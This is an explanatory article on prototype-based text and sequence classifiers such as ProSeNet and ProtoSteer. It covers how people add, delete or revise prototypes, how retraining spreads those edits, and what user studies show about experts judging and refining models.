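# Editing the Prototypes of Text and Sequence Classifiers to Change Their Behavior

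## Prototype classifiers for sequences and what it means to edit one

A prototype classifier is a neural network that assigns an input to a class by comparing it with a small set of stored example cases, called prototypes. In a sequence version, the input is ordered, such as the words of a restaurant review, the fault codes a car logs before a breakdown, or the entries in a patient's record. The classifier labels a new review negative because it is close to stored negative reviews, and the software can list which ones. Computer scientists call this case-based reasoning, after the way people solve a new problem by recalling a similar old one.

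Because people can read the prototypes, they can also find faults in them. A mechanic reviewing the prototypes of a fault-prediction model might find two that are nearly the same, one that makes no mechanical sense, or none that represents a common failure. Several systems let a user like this add, delete or rewrite a prototype and then update the rest of the classifier to match. The mechanic doesn't have to write code or label thousands of new examples. However, the list of prototypes doesn't show how much an edit will affect inputs that nobody has checked, and this is most of the difficulty in editing prototypes.

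### From a sequence to a class

The usual reference point for text and event sequences is ProSeNet (short for Prototype Sequence Network), which Yao Ming, Panpan Xu, Huamin Qu and Liu Ren introduced in 2019. Its encoder is a recurrent neural network, meaning one that reads a sequence item by item and updates an internal state as it goes. The encoder turns a sequence of any length into a vector h of fixed length. Next comes the prototype layer, which holds k vectors of that same length, p₁ to pₖ. For each prototype the layer measures the straight-line distance dᵢ between h and pᵢ and converts it into a similarity score:

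aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²)

The score is 1 when the input and the prototype have the same vector, and it falls off quickly: about 0.37 at a distance of 1, about 0.02 at a distance of 2. It never quite reaches zero. The output weights then turn the k scores into evidence for each class. They form a matrix W with a row per class and a column per prototype, and the evidence is

z = Wa

A last step, the softmax, exponentiates each class's total and divides by the sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

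ProSeNet keeps every entry of W at zero or above, so resemblance to a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it. Its explanations therefore cite only prototypes that the input resembles, as in "negative, because it is like these". By contrast, *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses negative weights in ProtoPNet, an image classifier that recognizes bird species from parts of a photograph. Training starts with a weight of −0.5 between each prototype and every class other than its own.

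ProSeNet classifies the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative. Its printed explanation lists two prototypes, with similarity scores of 0.69 and 0.30 and negative-class weights of 2.1 and 1.1. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 1.45 and 0.33, which add up to 1.78. The similarity formula implies that the prototypes are at distances of about 0.6 and 1.1 from the review. If these two prototypes were the only contributions, and a single rival class had no evidence, the softmax would give "negative" a probability of about 86%.

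Classifiers built on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, mostly measure similarity by angle instead of distance. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) attached a prototype layer to five pretrained models and tried both measures. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. On Yelp reviews, it gave higher accuracy than distance with all five models, though by less than one percentage point (for example, 92.10% against 91.34% with BERT). The choice matters more for editing than those margins suggest. ProSeNet's score is high only close to the prototype, while a cosine score declines slowly as the angle grows, so more inputs have a sizeable score for any given prototype.

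### Projection

People need to be able to read a prototype before they can edit it, but a learned prototype is not yet readable. Training adjusts the prototype vectors freely, so a vector need not correspond to any sentence. Running the encoder backwards to recover a text does not help much because, as Friedrich and colleagues point out, text is made of discrete units and the vector space is continuous.

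Oscar Li and colleagues faced the same problem with images in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017). They used an autoencoder (a paired encoder and decoder), whose encoder mapped images to vectors and whose decoder turned each prototype vector into a picture. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when the training data were natural photographs. They replaced it with projection, which moves each prototype vector, at intervals during training, onto the nearest vector from a real training example of the same class. The prototype then corresponds to that example, which can be looked up and displayed. ProSeNet projects its prototypes every few passes through the training data. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), who work with heart traces and audio, also distinguish projected prototypes from unprojected ones,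 which they describe as cluster centers that organize the vector space and were not designed as evidence for a person to inspect.

Projection moves the prototype vectors, which can lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on this harm for image classifiers. If projection moves each prototype by only a small fraction of the distance between that prototype and the closest part of the input, the correct class can lose only a limited amount of evidence, so a correct prediction with enough margin does not change. The proof assumes some simplifying conditions on the output weights and the number of prototypes. In practice, the loss of accuracy varies widely. Friedrich and colleagues compared two sentence encoders with and without projection, using ten prototypes. With SBERT, a model made for comparing sentences, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.6% on Yelp reviews, but from 83.1% to 73.2%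 on a dataset of toxic comments. With the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, accuracy on the toxic comments fell by 13 points.

The theorem concerns small moves to a nearby training example, so an editor can't rely on it. Replacing a review about slow service with one about rude staff may move the vector a long way.

Some systems display a text for a prototype without projecting the prototype onto it. Friedrich and colleagues found projection unsuitable for prototypes made of a few words from inside a sentence, because each word's vector depends so heavily on its context. For these prototypes, they display the nearest training text as an approximation and leave the vector unchanged. A person who judges the displayed text to be sound has therefore judged only something close to the prototype, and that judgment may not apply to the prototype itself.

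### Adding, deleting and revising

Text can be converted to a vector simply by running the encoder, but converting a vector back to text is harder. An edit therefore usually starts with a person typing or selecting a sequence, which the encoder converts into the vector that goes into the prototype layer. The person chooses the sequence, but the encoder's parameters determine which vector it maps to, and hence which inputs will score as similar to it.

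Adding a prototype appends one vector to the prototype layer and one column to W. That column has no learned values, so the new prototype contributes nothing until someone sets or trains its output weights. Deleting a prototype removes its vector and column and takes effect immediately, without training. Revising a prototype replaces its vector but can leave its column unchanged, in which case the new text keeps the weights that were trained for the old text. Friedrich and colleagues treat a replacement as a deletion plus an addition, so the new text does not keep the old weights.

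Most systems then retrain at least part of the model. Refitting means retraining only the output weights. This is a modest job because, with the encoder and prototypes fixed, it is ordinary logistic regression on k similarity scores, a convex problem with no misleading local optima. Fine-tuning means retraining the encoder as well, as ProSeNet does after an edit. This can change the vectors of all inputs, as well as the vector of the text the person has just typed.

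ProSeNet brought the prototype layer and projection from image recognition to sequences in 2019. *ProtoSteer* (2019) gave it a visual interface, which domain experts tried on text sentiment and vehicle fault logs. Proto-Trex, by Friedrich and colleagues, followed for transformers in 2021 and 2022, with an interactive version that refits the output weights after a user adds, removes or replaces a prototype. In image recognition, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cut the wait after an edit to seconds by computing a large family of equally good output weights in advance. *ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) let experts reshape the prototypes of a forecasting model, rather than a classifier, for series such as electricity demand. Prototypes reached language models in 2026. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues,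 2026) replaced the attention mechanism with a prototype module and described targeted edits as a potential use. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presented models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in which a user can suppress a prototype without fine-tuning.

### Three things an edit may change

Editing a prototype may change the explanation people see, the predictions on inputs similar to the prototype, and the predictions on all other inputs. Reports of successful editing often concern the explanation, which is the easiest of the three to check and the least informative about the other two. Even if the explanation and the predictions on similar inputs both change as intended, predictions on other inputs may not have stayed the same or changed correctly. A successful change to the explanation alone does not show that predictions on similar inputs changed as intended.

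A correct explanation can be compatible with more than one prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give a small example with an image classifier that has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin. One picture has similarity scores of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The 8 is for a prototype of a royal penguin's beak. The class totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the output is "royal". If the software displays only the top prototype, the explanation is the royal beak. A second picture has scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The explanation is the same, because the royal beak is still the top prototype with the same score, but the totals are now 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the output is "emperor". The two moderate similarities that were not displayed, 6 and 7, outweighed the 8. The example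 is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier that adds up weighted similarities and shows only the top few, including text classifiers. Improving the displayed prototype in such a classifier therefore improves only one term in the sum.

For predictions on similar inputs, the natural unit is the prototype's neighborhood, the set of inputs for which it is the closest prototype. Its boundary depends on how the encoder represents similarity, which may not match a reader's judgment. The evidence on this comes from images. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that crafted noise and even JPEG compression artefacts could make ProtoPNet's similarity scores misleading. A later review, *This looks like what?* (2025), argues that a score does not reveal whether color or shape produced it, and calls cosine similarity an unreliable metric.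 In text, an editor might delete a prototype about slow service expecting to affect only complaints about slow service, when the encoder has grouped that prototype with angry reviews of every kind. Such grouping seems likely in sentiment models, since Friedrich and colleagues report that any two clearly negative prototypes in theirs had a similarity above 0.5.

The reach of an edit, meaning the set of inputs whose predictions or scores change because of it, is wider than the prototype's neighborhood even before any retraining. In the pizza review example, under the same simplifying assumptions, the closest listed prototype has a score of 0.69. Deleting only that prototype cuts the evidence for "negative" from 1.78 to 0.33 and the probability from 86% to about 58%. Deleting only the other prototype, whose neighborhood does not include the review, still lowers the probability to about 81%.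 The prediction stays negative in both cases, but it would have flipped for a review closer to the borderline.

Refitting widens the edit's effect further. Suppose the classifier has lost the first prototype, and refitting restores this review's old total by changing only the second prototype's weight. That weight would have to rise from 1.1 to about 5.9. It applies to every input, so a review that matches the second prototype exactly would now receive 5.9 units of negative evidence instead of 1.1. The weights of unedited prototypes change to make up for the edited one, which is called compensation. A real refit balances thousands of reviews and would rarely rely so heavily on one prototype, but compensation does happen. In one of the bird classifiers of Donnelly and colleagues, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

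Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect any of this. In the Yelp experiments of Friedrich and colleagues, accuracy stayed between 93.6% and 93.8% whatever the user did to one influential prototype, including replacing a rambling complaint with the sentence "They offer a bad service." This is good evidence that the edits did no net harm on that test set. But accuracy would be the same whether an edit changed only the displayed text or made a hundred correct predictions wrong and a hundred wrong ones right.

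## Choosing which prototypes to change

To choose which prototype to change, an editor needs evidence about each one: which class it supports, how many inputs lie closest to it, and how often the classifier gets those inputs right. Test accuracy for the whole classifier doesn't provide this. *ProtoSteer*, the visual interface for ProSeNet, collects this evidence on one screen, which an editor can work through to inspect the prototypes. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the system's four coordinated views and presents it as a typical example of people refining a model directly, rather than correcting its outputs and letting the software adjust the model.

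### Reading the list of prototypes

ProtoSteer's main view has a row for each prototype. The row shows the prototype's sequence as a line of boxes, one per word or event, and a bar in each box shows how much that item matters. One column gives the prototype's output weight for each class. Another uses a stacked bar to summarize the inputs closest to the prototype. The bar's width shows how many inputs there are, its colors show which classes the model assigned to them, and its fill is solid for right predictions and patterned for wrong ones. A mechanic might see from a single row that a prototype counts toward "brake failure", that 200 logs lie closest to it, and that the model gets 60 of them wrong.

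Sorting the rows by accuracy brings prototypes like this one to the top and is the quickest way to find a fault, but accuracy doesn't show how many inputs are in a neighborhood. A neighborhood of 8 inputs with 2 errors has an accuracy of 75%, and one of 800 inputs with 80 errors has an accuracy of 90%. The sort puts the small neighborhood first, although the large one has forty times as many errors. Users can spot such cases by the width of the bar.

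A low accuracy also shows only where the errors are, not which prototype produced them. Suppose a misclassified review has a similarity score of 0.5 with its closest prototype, whose weight for the wrong class is 0.2, and a score of 0.3 with another prototype, whose weight for the wrong class is 2. The closest prototype contributed 0.1 to the mistake and the other contributed 0.6, yet the error appears in the closest one's row, so an editor relying on that row would delete the wrong prototype. Multiplying the scores by the weights for a few misclassified inputs before deleting anything can show which prototype contributed most.

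To look more closely at a prototype, the editor can drag it into the detail view, which shows the sequences in its neighborhood. Another view plots the encoder's internal state as a path in two dimensions as it reads the prototype item by item. A long jump in the path usually marks an item that changed the state a lot. If the prototype is a complaint, a jump at the word "slow" is reassuring, but a jump at the name of a restaurant chain is worth looking into. Flattening the states to two dimensions distorts the distances between them, so a jump is only a hint to follow up.

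### Why the text alone misleads

A prototype's neighbors can show, at least roughly, whether the encoder placed it by topic, tone, length or vocabulary, which the prototype's text alone doesn't show. The neighbors should share whatever the encoder responded to.

An editor who judges a prototype only by its text may delete a useful one or keep a poor one. Suppose a prototype that counts toward "negative" reads "We had been looking forward to this place for months", and 285 of its 300 neighbors are complaints that begin with the writer's high hopes. The vector detects disappointed customers fairly well, and only the displayed example is poor. Now suppose another prototype reads "The service was terrible", but its neighbors are an even mix of praise and complaints about service. The text is clearly negative, but the vector responds to the topic of service and is little help in predicting whether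 the customer liked it.

In the ProSeNet study, Ming and colleagues used judgments from crowd workers to guide their edits to a model of Yelp reviews. Their rule was to delete a prototype if its neighbors disagreed in sentiment, and to replace it if the neighbors agreed but its own text was misleading. This rule handles both cases above correctly because the neighbors determine whether the vector is worth keeping, and the text determines only whether a person can understand the prototype.

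A replacement should be close to the old vector, or it will no longer represent the neighborhood that made the prototype worth keeping. The old vector's neighbors are therefore natural candidates. *ProtoExplorer* (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo et al., 2023) applies this idea in a tool for detecting deepfakes, where the prototypes are short cropped video clips. When a user selects a clip to replace, the tool shows a gallery of nearby alternatives. The user can also choose from a map of all the candidates, which is more useful for covering a part of the space that has no prototype yet.

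### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

Neighbors can disagree because the data are ambiguous, in which case no choice of prototype will separate them. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a case like this in a collection of heartbeat recordings. Some beats look almost identical but carry different labels. The physicians who labelled them could see the beats before and after, but the classifier receives one beat at a time. Deleting a prototype from such a region moves its disagreeing neighbors to the next closest prototypes, which then look worse. An editor who follows the rule strictly could delete several sound prototypes in a row.

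Disagreement among neighbors can also be harmless, because the model may use other prototypes to distinguish them. Suppose 300 reviews lie closest to one prototype. The model calls 150 of them negative and is right about 140, and it calls the other 150 positive and is right about 135. The true labels are then split almost evenly, with 155 negative and 145 positive, but the model gets 275 of the 300 right. The rule would delete this prototype. The loss might be small, since the prototype does little to separate the two classes here. However, deleting it removes some evidence for one class from all 300 reviews at once, which could change the predictions for borderline reviews until refitting restores the balance. For a two-class model, the user can work out these numbers from ProtoSteer's stacked bar. Adding the solid part of one color to the patterned part of the other gives the number of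 inputs whose true label is the first color's class.

The more worrying failure is a prototype whose neighbors share a sentiment but are grouped together for some other reason. For example, all the neighbors of a negative prototype might be reviews of one unpopular restaurant chain. The reviews are all negative, the model classifies them correctly, and the prototype is a readable complaint, so neither the rule nor a sort by accuracy would flag it. But the vector may be responding to the chain's name, in which case the model would classify a happy customer's review of that chain as negative.

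A better way to test this is to change an input and see what happens. When Suresh and colleagues erased the inner rings from a hand-drawn sketch of an onion, its nearest neighbors changed to almost all blueberries, which suggests that the model had come to associate inner circles with onions. An editor of text prototypes could similarly remove the chain's name from a few neighbors and check whether their similarity scores fall. This takes minutes, and reading more neighbors can't settle the question because all of them contain the name.

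### Duplicates and gaps

By default, ProtoSteer sorts prototypes by similarity, grouping them by the distances between their vectors so that near-duplicates are next to each other. A filter lists the prototypes closest to any selected one (the closest ten in one version). The view of the encoder's paths adds contours that show where each prototype's neighbors lie, and two prototypes whose contours overlap heavily are probably redundant.

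Duplicates are the safest prototypes to delete because the remaining prototype can take over the deleted one's weight. If two prototypes have the same vector, every input has the same similarity score a with both. If their weights for "negative" are 2.1 and 1.1, together they contribute 2.1a + 1.1a = 3.2a. Deleting one and raising the other's weight to 3.2 therefore leaves the evidence unchanged for every input. In practice, duplicates have similar rather than identical vectors, so the match is approximate and gets worse the more the vectors differ.

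Whether two prototypes are redundant depends on the distance between their vectors. Two reviews about slow service may read alike but have vectors that are far apart, so deleting one may change predictions that the other can't restore. A review about slow service and one about rude staff may have nearly the same vector. A reader would want to keep both, but showing both suggests a distinction that the classifier hardly makes.

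Missing prototypes are harder to find than duplicates because they don't appear in the list. ProtoSteer's event filter helps users who already suspect a particular gap. For example, a mechanic can enter a fault code and see whether any prototype contains it. A more systematic check would list the inputs whose highest similarity score is low, since the model classifies these without a strong resemblance to any prototype.

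The deepfake tool's equivalent check is a map of where the prototypes fall on the face. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues noticed from this map that their detector's prototypes were unevenly spread. Adjusting the training objective and adding more prototypes did not even them out, which is part of their argument for letting a person choose.

To fill a gap, the user needs a sequence to add, and ProtoSteer can search the stored data for one. Exact matching scores a stored sequence s′ against a query s by the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

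score = length of LCS(s′, s) / length of s

For a query of fault codes A, B, C, the log A, X, B, Y, C scores 1, while the log C, B, A scores only 1/3 because no two of its codes are in the query's order. The formula divides only by the query's length, so extra events in the log don't lower the score. This suits a search for a known pattern in a noisy log, but very long logs will sometimes match by accident.

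Soft matching looks for similar meaning. It runs the encoder on the most common short phrases in the training data, compares their vectors with the query's, and returns sequences that contain the closest phrases. A search for "slow service" might return a sequence containing "waited forever". However, the results depend on the same encoder that the editor is trying to correct. If the encoder confuses complaints about waiting with complaints about price, the search will mix them too. Relying on the encoder helps when the editor wants a replacement close to an old vector, but exact matching is better for finding examples of something the model has failed to learn.

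### Comparing versions

ProtoSteer colors edited prototypes by the type of edit and keeps a history of earlier versions that the user can return to. After an update, the user can compare two versions of the model. The comparison shows how the neighborhood of each prototype has changed, instead of listing changes in the network's parameters, which most people couldn't interpret.

This is a sensible summary of what the encoder has done, but it doesn't show which decisions an edit has altered. A review can keep the same closest prototype and still change class because the output weights have changed, or it can move to a new neighborhood without changing class. A user who wants to know which decisions changed also needs a list of changed predictions alongside the neighborhoods.

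ProtoExplorer makes its comparison earlier, before the user confirms a change. When a user proposes to delete or replace a clip, the tool retrains the last layer, runs the revised detector on separate test data, and displays the differences within a few seconds. The display includes a table of right and wrong predictions for each class, with improvements in green and losses in red. This works well for choosing between candidates, since the user can spot a bad one in seconds and reject it before it enters the model. Like overall accuracy, though, the table can't show new errors that are offset by corrections.

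Evidence that specialists can carry out this kind of inspection comes from small studies. ProtoSteer concludes from its case studies with domain experts that involving such users can give a more interpretable model with concise prototypes at similar accuracy. The case studies demonstrate the whole process, but they include no comparison that would separate the effect of the experts' knowledge from the effect of having fewer or shorter prototypes.

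De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues worked with five video experts who had each been at the Netherlands Forensic Institute for more than nine years. In sessions of 90 to 110 minutes, the experts explored the detector, analyzed a disputed video without knowing whether it was genuine, deleted and replaced prototypes, and then analyzed the video again with the refined model. They thought aloud as they worked, and their comments shaped the next version of ProtoExplorer. The researchers concluded from the sessions that exploring prototypes is useful for this work. They did not compare ProtoExplorer with the experts' existing software, saying the systems differ in too many ways for a fair test. Two of the researchers also belong to the institute, so the experts were reviewing colleagues' work. The study is useful for designing an interface, but much less useful for estimating how often an expert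 picks the right prototype to change.

### From ten prototypes to sixteen thousand

All of this assumes there are few enough prototypes for a person to look at every one. Proto-Trex, the transformer system of Friedrich and colleagues, used 10 prototypes in its editing experiments. ProSeNet's Yelp model had 80 effective prototypes. PRISM, a family of prototype language models from 2026, has 16,384.

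At one minute each, reading 10 prototypes takes 10 minutes, reading 80 takes an hour and twenty minutes, and reading 16,384 takes about 273 hours. The work of checking for duplicates by eye grows even faster, because it requires comparing pairs. Ten prototypes make 45 pairs, 80 make 3,160, and 16,384 make about 134 million. A person can hold ten prototypes in mind and weigh them against each other. With 80, sorting and filtering help, but a person can still read them all in an afternoon.

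When a model has thousands of prototypes, the software has to choose which ones to show. PRISM labels its prototypes automatically and picks out candidates by filtering the labels by keyword. Someone who wants to reduce a model's use of a certain kind of text enters some terms and gets a short list. Because the search finds only what the user thought to look for, it can miss an unexpected fault that reading the full list might have revealed. The user also has to judge a prototype by its label instead of its neighbors, which creates a problem similar to judging it by its text. A search for medical terms will miss a prototype labelled "travel writing" even if a tenth of its neighbors are medical advice.

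A quick way to check a filter like this is to read a random sample of the prototypes it rejects. If the filter rejects about 16,000 prototypes, and an editor reads the neighborhoods of 200 of them and finds 2 that should have been on the short list, that would suggest the filter missed about 160 in all. The margin of error is wide because the estimate rests on two cases. If the short list had 50 entries, then by this estimate most of the relevant prototypes are still in the model, which the editor would have had no reason to suspect without the sample.

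### How well people judge models through examples

The procedure relies on people drawing sound conclusions from examples. For sequences, some of the best evidence on this point comes from a study by Suresh and colleagues, in which 11 physicians and 3 fourth-year medical students assessed a neural network that sorts single heartbeats into a normal class and three kinds of irregular beat. The network classified 98.3% of test beats correctly overall, but only about 70% in each of the two rarest classes, which together made up 3.5% of the data.

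For each beat, the interface retrieved the 50 training examples with the closest vectors. It showed them as a row of dots ordered by similarity and colored by class, with a chart of how many belonged to each class. Participants could select a section of the row to see those heartbeats overlaid. How closely the curves matched showed whether the network had found consistent examples.

Every participant used, in random order, this display and a more common kind of explanation that highlights the parts of the input that mattered most to the prediction. With the highlights, participants often accepted wrong predictions. They reversed their first assessment and looked for something in the heartbeat that would justify the network's answer. With the neighbors, they could better tell whether variation came from natural ambiguity in heartbeats or from a network that had learned the wrong features,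 and they could connect the network's uncertainty to medical concepts they already used.

In another condition, participants could also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen part of the heartbeat and see how the neighbors changed. They used this to form and test guesses about how the network made its predictions. This condition always came last, so some of its benefit may come from practice. The researchers recruited participants from their own contacts, and the findings come largely from what people said and did while thinking aloud. With 14 participants, the study gives convincing evidence of the kinds of reasoning that examples encourage, but little evidence of how often that reasoning is correct.

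A single displayed prototype may lead readers to rationalize a prediction, as highlights did, because they can usually find some way in which two cases are alike. The physicians had 50 cases to compare, including some from other classes, and could notice when the cases didn't fit together. This supports inspecting the neighborhood more strongly than it supports the usual explanation in a prototype classifier, which lists two or three stored cases.

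Judging a model is also easier than improving it. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) tested whether medical knowledge helps people improve a model. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees online, most of them in their twenties, and gave them a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index. The training data had known faults, including many zero values and far more patients without diabetes than with it. Half of the participants could choose which variables to include and set upper and lower limits on their values. The other half could only review and accept corrections that an algorithm proposed. Both groups had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

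In the manual group, 84% of participants (about 31 of 37) ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% (about 25 of 37) in the automated group. The difference in accuracy between the groups was statistically significant. On average, 71% of the settings that manual users tried improved accuracy, compared with 51% for the automated group. Manual users clicked more, but their trust in the system changed no more than that of the automated group.

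These results are encouraging for giving domain experts direct control, but they don't clearly show that medical knowledge was responsible. The study had no comparison group without medical training. Participants were told to make accuracy as high as possible and could keep trying, so people without that training might also have done well by changing settings and keeping whatever worked.

Neither study tests prototype editing. The physicians changed inputs to a fixed network, and the diabetes participants changed variables and ranges but never chose individual examples to add or remove. The crowd study of ProSeNet and a user study of image classifiers by Donnelly and colleagues are more direct tests. Still, the diabetes study gives a rough estimate of how often a reasonable change by a trained person fails to help. This happened close to three times in ten, on a small model with eight variables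 and a visible accuracy score. Some participants lost confidence when their changes made the model worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend keeping a record of changes that users can reverse, and having a group of peers approve each change before it takes effect. ProtoSteer already has such a record. A second reader would be particularly useful for replacements, because the editor has to judge whether a text is misleading and may have read the neighbors too recently to see it as a newcomer would.

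## Editing prototypes and fine-tuning the whole model

After a user adds, deletes or rewrites prototypes, the software has to adjust the rest of the classifier to fit the new list. ProSeNet does this by fine-tuning on the original labelled data without changing the text of any prototype.

Fine-tuning the whole model adjusts far more numbers than refitting the output weights. ProSeNet's model for sorting Yelp reviews into positive and negative started with 100 prototypes, so it has only 200 output weights. Its encoder stores 100 numbers for each of more than 6,000 words, which makes over 600,000 adjustable numbers, not counting the recurrent network. Fine-tuning can therefore adapt the model to an edit much better than refitting can, but it can also change the model in many more ways that the user didn't ask for.

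### From a committed edit to an updated model

The patent on ProSeNet, *System and method for interpretable sequence and time-series data modeling* (2023), sets out the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The user commits a set of additions, deletions and revisions. Each prototype on the new list has a text, seqᵢ.
2. The software runs each text through the current encoder r and uses the result as the prototype's vector, so that pᵢ = r(seqᵢ).
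3. The software takes a batch of labelled training examples, measures the model's errors on them, and adjusts the encoder and the output weights to reduce those errors. It doesn't adjust the prototype vectors directly.
4. The encoder is now slightly different, so the software encodes all the prototype texts again. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until training ends.
5. The user inspects the updated model and can start another round of edits.

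Ordinary ProSeNet training could undo an edit because it moves the prototype vectors freely and regularly applies projection. If a user entered "waited an hour for cold food", training could move the vector, and projection could then replace the text with a complaint about parking. ProSeNet therefore switches projection off during fine-tuning. Projection is also unnecessary at this stage because each vector is always the encoding of the displayed text.

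Encoding the texts again at every step also matters because the encoder keeps changing. A prototype vector stored at the time of the edit would soon differ from the one the encoder assigns to the same text. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) solves a similar problem for an image classifier that learns new classes over time. It stores example images instead of vectors and recomputes each class's prototype with the current encoder. The paper contrasts this with ordinary output weights, which need updating whenever the encoder changes. ProSeNet's prototypes follow the encoder automatically, but it also has output weights, which it has to train at the same time as the encoder.

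The main argument for retraining the encoder is that a new prototype may have few inputs near it. Suppose a mechanic adds a fault log as a prototype of a failure the model keeps missing. If the encoder is frozen, the prototype can help only with logs that already have similar vectors. Fine-tuning can move the vectors of other logs toward it. In *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) explain a result with their system, ProtoryNet, in the same way. ProtoryNet matches each sentence of a review to one prototype. It did well with few prototypes when the encoder was fine-tuned, because training could move sentences toward the prototypes they matched, but it needed more prototypes to cover the same space when the encoder was frozen.

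Fine-tuning the encoder can raise accuracy substantially. With 200 prototypes, ProtoryNet reached 96.2% on Yelp reviews with fine-tuning and 94.1% without it. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the figures were 88.1% and 77.1%. These experiments did not involve editing prototypes, but they suggest a reason for caution, since training may move an input close to a prototype whether or not a reader would find the two alike.

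### The terms that keep acting on the encoder

Step 3 reduces more than prediction errors. The full quantity that ProSeNet minimizes, called the loss, is

Loss = CE + λ_c R_c + λ_e R_e + λ_d R_d + λ₁‖W‖₁

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The other four terms cover clustering, evidence, diversity and sparsity, and each λ sets the weight of its term. The designers added these four terms to make prototypes readable, but the terms also affect what happens to an edit during fine-tuning.

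The clustering term R_c sums the squared distance from each training input to its closest prototype, so minimizing it pulls inputs toward prototypes. Deleting a prototype can make this pull much stronger for the inputs that were closest to it. For example, a review at a distance of 0.3 from its closest prototype contributes 0.09 to the sum. If a user deletes that prototype and the next closest is 1.5 away, the contribution rises to 2.25. The term also ignores labels, so it pulls a happy customer's review toward a complaint if the complaint is the closest prototype. Only the cross-entropy opposes this. A designer can turn the pull off by setting λ_c to zero, as Ming and colleagues did for a classifier of protein sequences.

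The evidence term R_e works in the opposite direction, taking each prototype's squared distance to the closest training input. This keeps prototypes near real examples. The prototypes here are stored examples, in *iCaRL*'s terms, and if an edited prototype's text is in the training set, a search of the whole set gives a distance of zero, so the term has no effect. But searching the whole set at every step takes a lot of computation, and ProSeNet can search only the current batch instead. The batch usually doesn't contain the prototype's own text, so the term pulls some other review toward the prototype. If the text isn't in the training set, the distance may not be zero even in a full search. This can happen with sentences that users write and with prototypes that ProSeNet has shortened by dropping words, which cut the average length on Yelp from 20.1 words to 15.1.

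Both terms came from an image classifier. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* removed each in turn from a model that judged the angle of a car in a picture. Without the evidence term, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. Without the clustering term, some prototypes became similar to each other and the set no longer covered the full range of inputs. In ProSeNet's fine-tuning, the user's texts already guarantee readable prototypes, so the evidence term is less necessary. The clustering term still determines how tightly inputs gather around the prototypes.

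The diversity term R_d penalizes pairs of prototypes whose vectors are closer than a threshold, which Ming and colleagues set to 1 or 2. With a threshold of 1, a pair at a distance of 0.4 adds a penalty of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, a pair at 0.8 adds 0.04, and a pair at 1 or more adds nothing. In ordinary training, the term spreads the prototypes out. In fine-tuning, its effect depends on whether the software traces the penalty back through the encoder, which the published procedure doesn't specify. If it does, and a user has added two near-duplicate prototypes, training will push their vectors apart even if the user considers the texts equivalent. If the software instead treats the prototype vectors as constants during each adjustment, the penalty can't influence the encoder, and the near-duplicates will stay close unless something else separates them.

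Finally, the sparsity term penalizes the sum of the output weights, so a weight stays above zero only if raising it reduces the rest of the loss by at least as much as it adds to the penalty. Ming and colleagues call a prototype effective if its largest weight exceeds a tenth of the largest weight in the matrix. In the Yelp model, 80 of the 100 prototypes were effective, as were 23 of the 30 in a model of heartbeat recordings. A prototype that a user adds could be ineffective, in which case it would appear on the list but contribute very little to any prediction.

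### Why the text stays and the neighborhood moves

Fine-tuning the encoder can change a prototype's role without changing its text, because similarity scores depend on the distances between vectors. Suppose a review's vector is at a distance of 0.6 from that of a prototype whose weight for "negative" is 2.1. The similarity score is 0.70, and the prototype contributes about 1.5 to the evidence for "negative". If fine-tuning moves the two vectors 1.2 apart, the score falls to 0.24 and the contribution to 0.5, although both texts and the weight are unchanged. The review may also now be closer to another prototype, which would put it in a different neighborhood.

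Fine-tuning can move a prototype without changing the model's predictions. If it shifted every vector by the same amount in the same direction, all the distances would stay the same and so would every prediction. An editor who wants to know whether a prototype's role has changed should therefore compare its similarity scores on a fixed set of inputs before and after the update, rather than its old and new vectors, which would be misleading.

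Research on image networks suggests how serious such movement can be. In *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020) define semantic drift as the change in a class's average vector after further training. They trained networks on new classes without access to the old data and found that accuracy on the old classes fell. Networks trained directly on distances between images lost 24 to 43 percentage points less accuracy on three datasets than networks trained with a softmax. A softmax-trained network lost about as much accuracy when it classified by the nearest prototype, so using that rule wasn't enough to get the benefit. ProSeNet trains with a softmax plus its distance terms, so its prototypes don't by themselves guarantee stability. But it fine-tunes on all the original data, which should make its drift much milder than in these experiments.

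### The class that a user has in mind

Ming and colleagues assume that users can express what they know as input-output pairs. For example, a user may know that a review containing "food is good" is typically positive. The fine-tuning procedure enforces only the input, by fixing the pattern "food is good", and learns the output weights from the training labels.

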